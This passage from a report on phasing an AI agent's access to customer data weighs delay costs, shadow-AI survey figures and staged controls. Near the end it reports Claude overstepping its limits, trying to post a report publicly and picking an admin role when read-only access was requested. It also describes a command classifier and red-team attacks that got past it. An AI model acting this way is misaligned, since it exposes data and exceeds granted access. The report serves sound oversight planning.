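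In the supplier's case, waiting six weeks for the full copy costs about $21,000 in lost work. If p without the controls is 1%, opening the copy on the first day would add about $137,000 in expected losses over those six weeks. Waiting is the better choice whenever p without the controls is above 0.15%. But the argument is right once the controls have passed, because each further month of delay then costs $15,000 and makes nobody safer. The supplier should therefore set a date for the decision and name the person who makes it.

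Another argument is that staff who cannot get approved access will use something worse. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey in which three-quarters of the employees who used unapproved tools had shared possibly sensitive information with those tools. The damage seems to be growing. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts incidents involving such tools at 43%, up from 20% a year earlier.

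Giving employees an approved AI tool does not by itself stop them from using personal ones. Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers and found that 88% of those with an approved tool also used personal ones for work, often to save time. In the accountancy journal's survey, 52% had approved tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs. The quality of the approved tool therefore seems to matter as much as having one.

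The number of records also matters here. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that a frustrated developer pastes 500 customer rows into a personal chatbot. At $10 a record, the expected loss is $1,000 a month. That is a good reason to offer the masked sample quickly, but not to open a million records to the agent. If developers can export the entire customer table, a million records are already at risk, and the supplier should remove that permission whatever it decides about the agent.

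A company that gives its developers nothing for six weeks can expect some of them to find their own workaround. The supplier should therefore open the first grant in week one and the masked sample in week three, rather than hold everything back until the last control is ready.

Finally, some controls improve only when people use them. The best example is Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that looks at each command before it runs. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers had seen. Apollo Research, a safety company, then attacked it for two weeks and found gaps that no design review would have found in full. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

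But neither the testers nor the attackers needed customer data, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and Apollo's attacks were synthetic. The supplier can likewise improve its controls with invented and masked records. Also, a classifier that misses 7% of attacks is not a structural control, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

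Real work reveals problems that a tester might not think of. Inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive once failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Another time, somebody asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked both actions. If the agent does real tasks on the masked sample from week three, the supplier's engineers can read every blocked action and add a test to the table for each new kind before the agent gets access to live records in week five.
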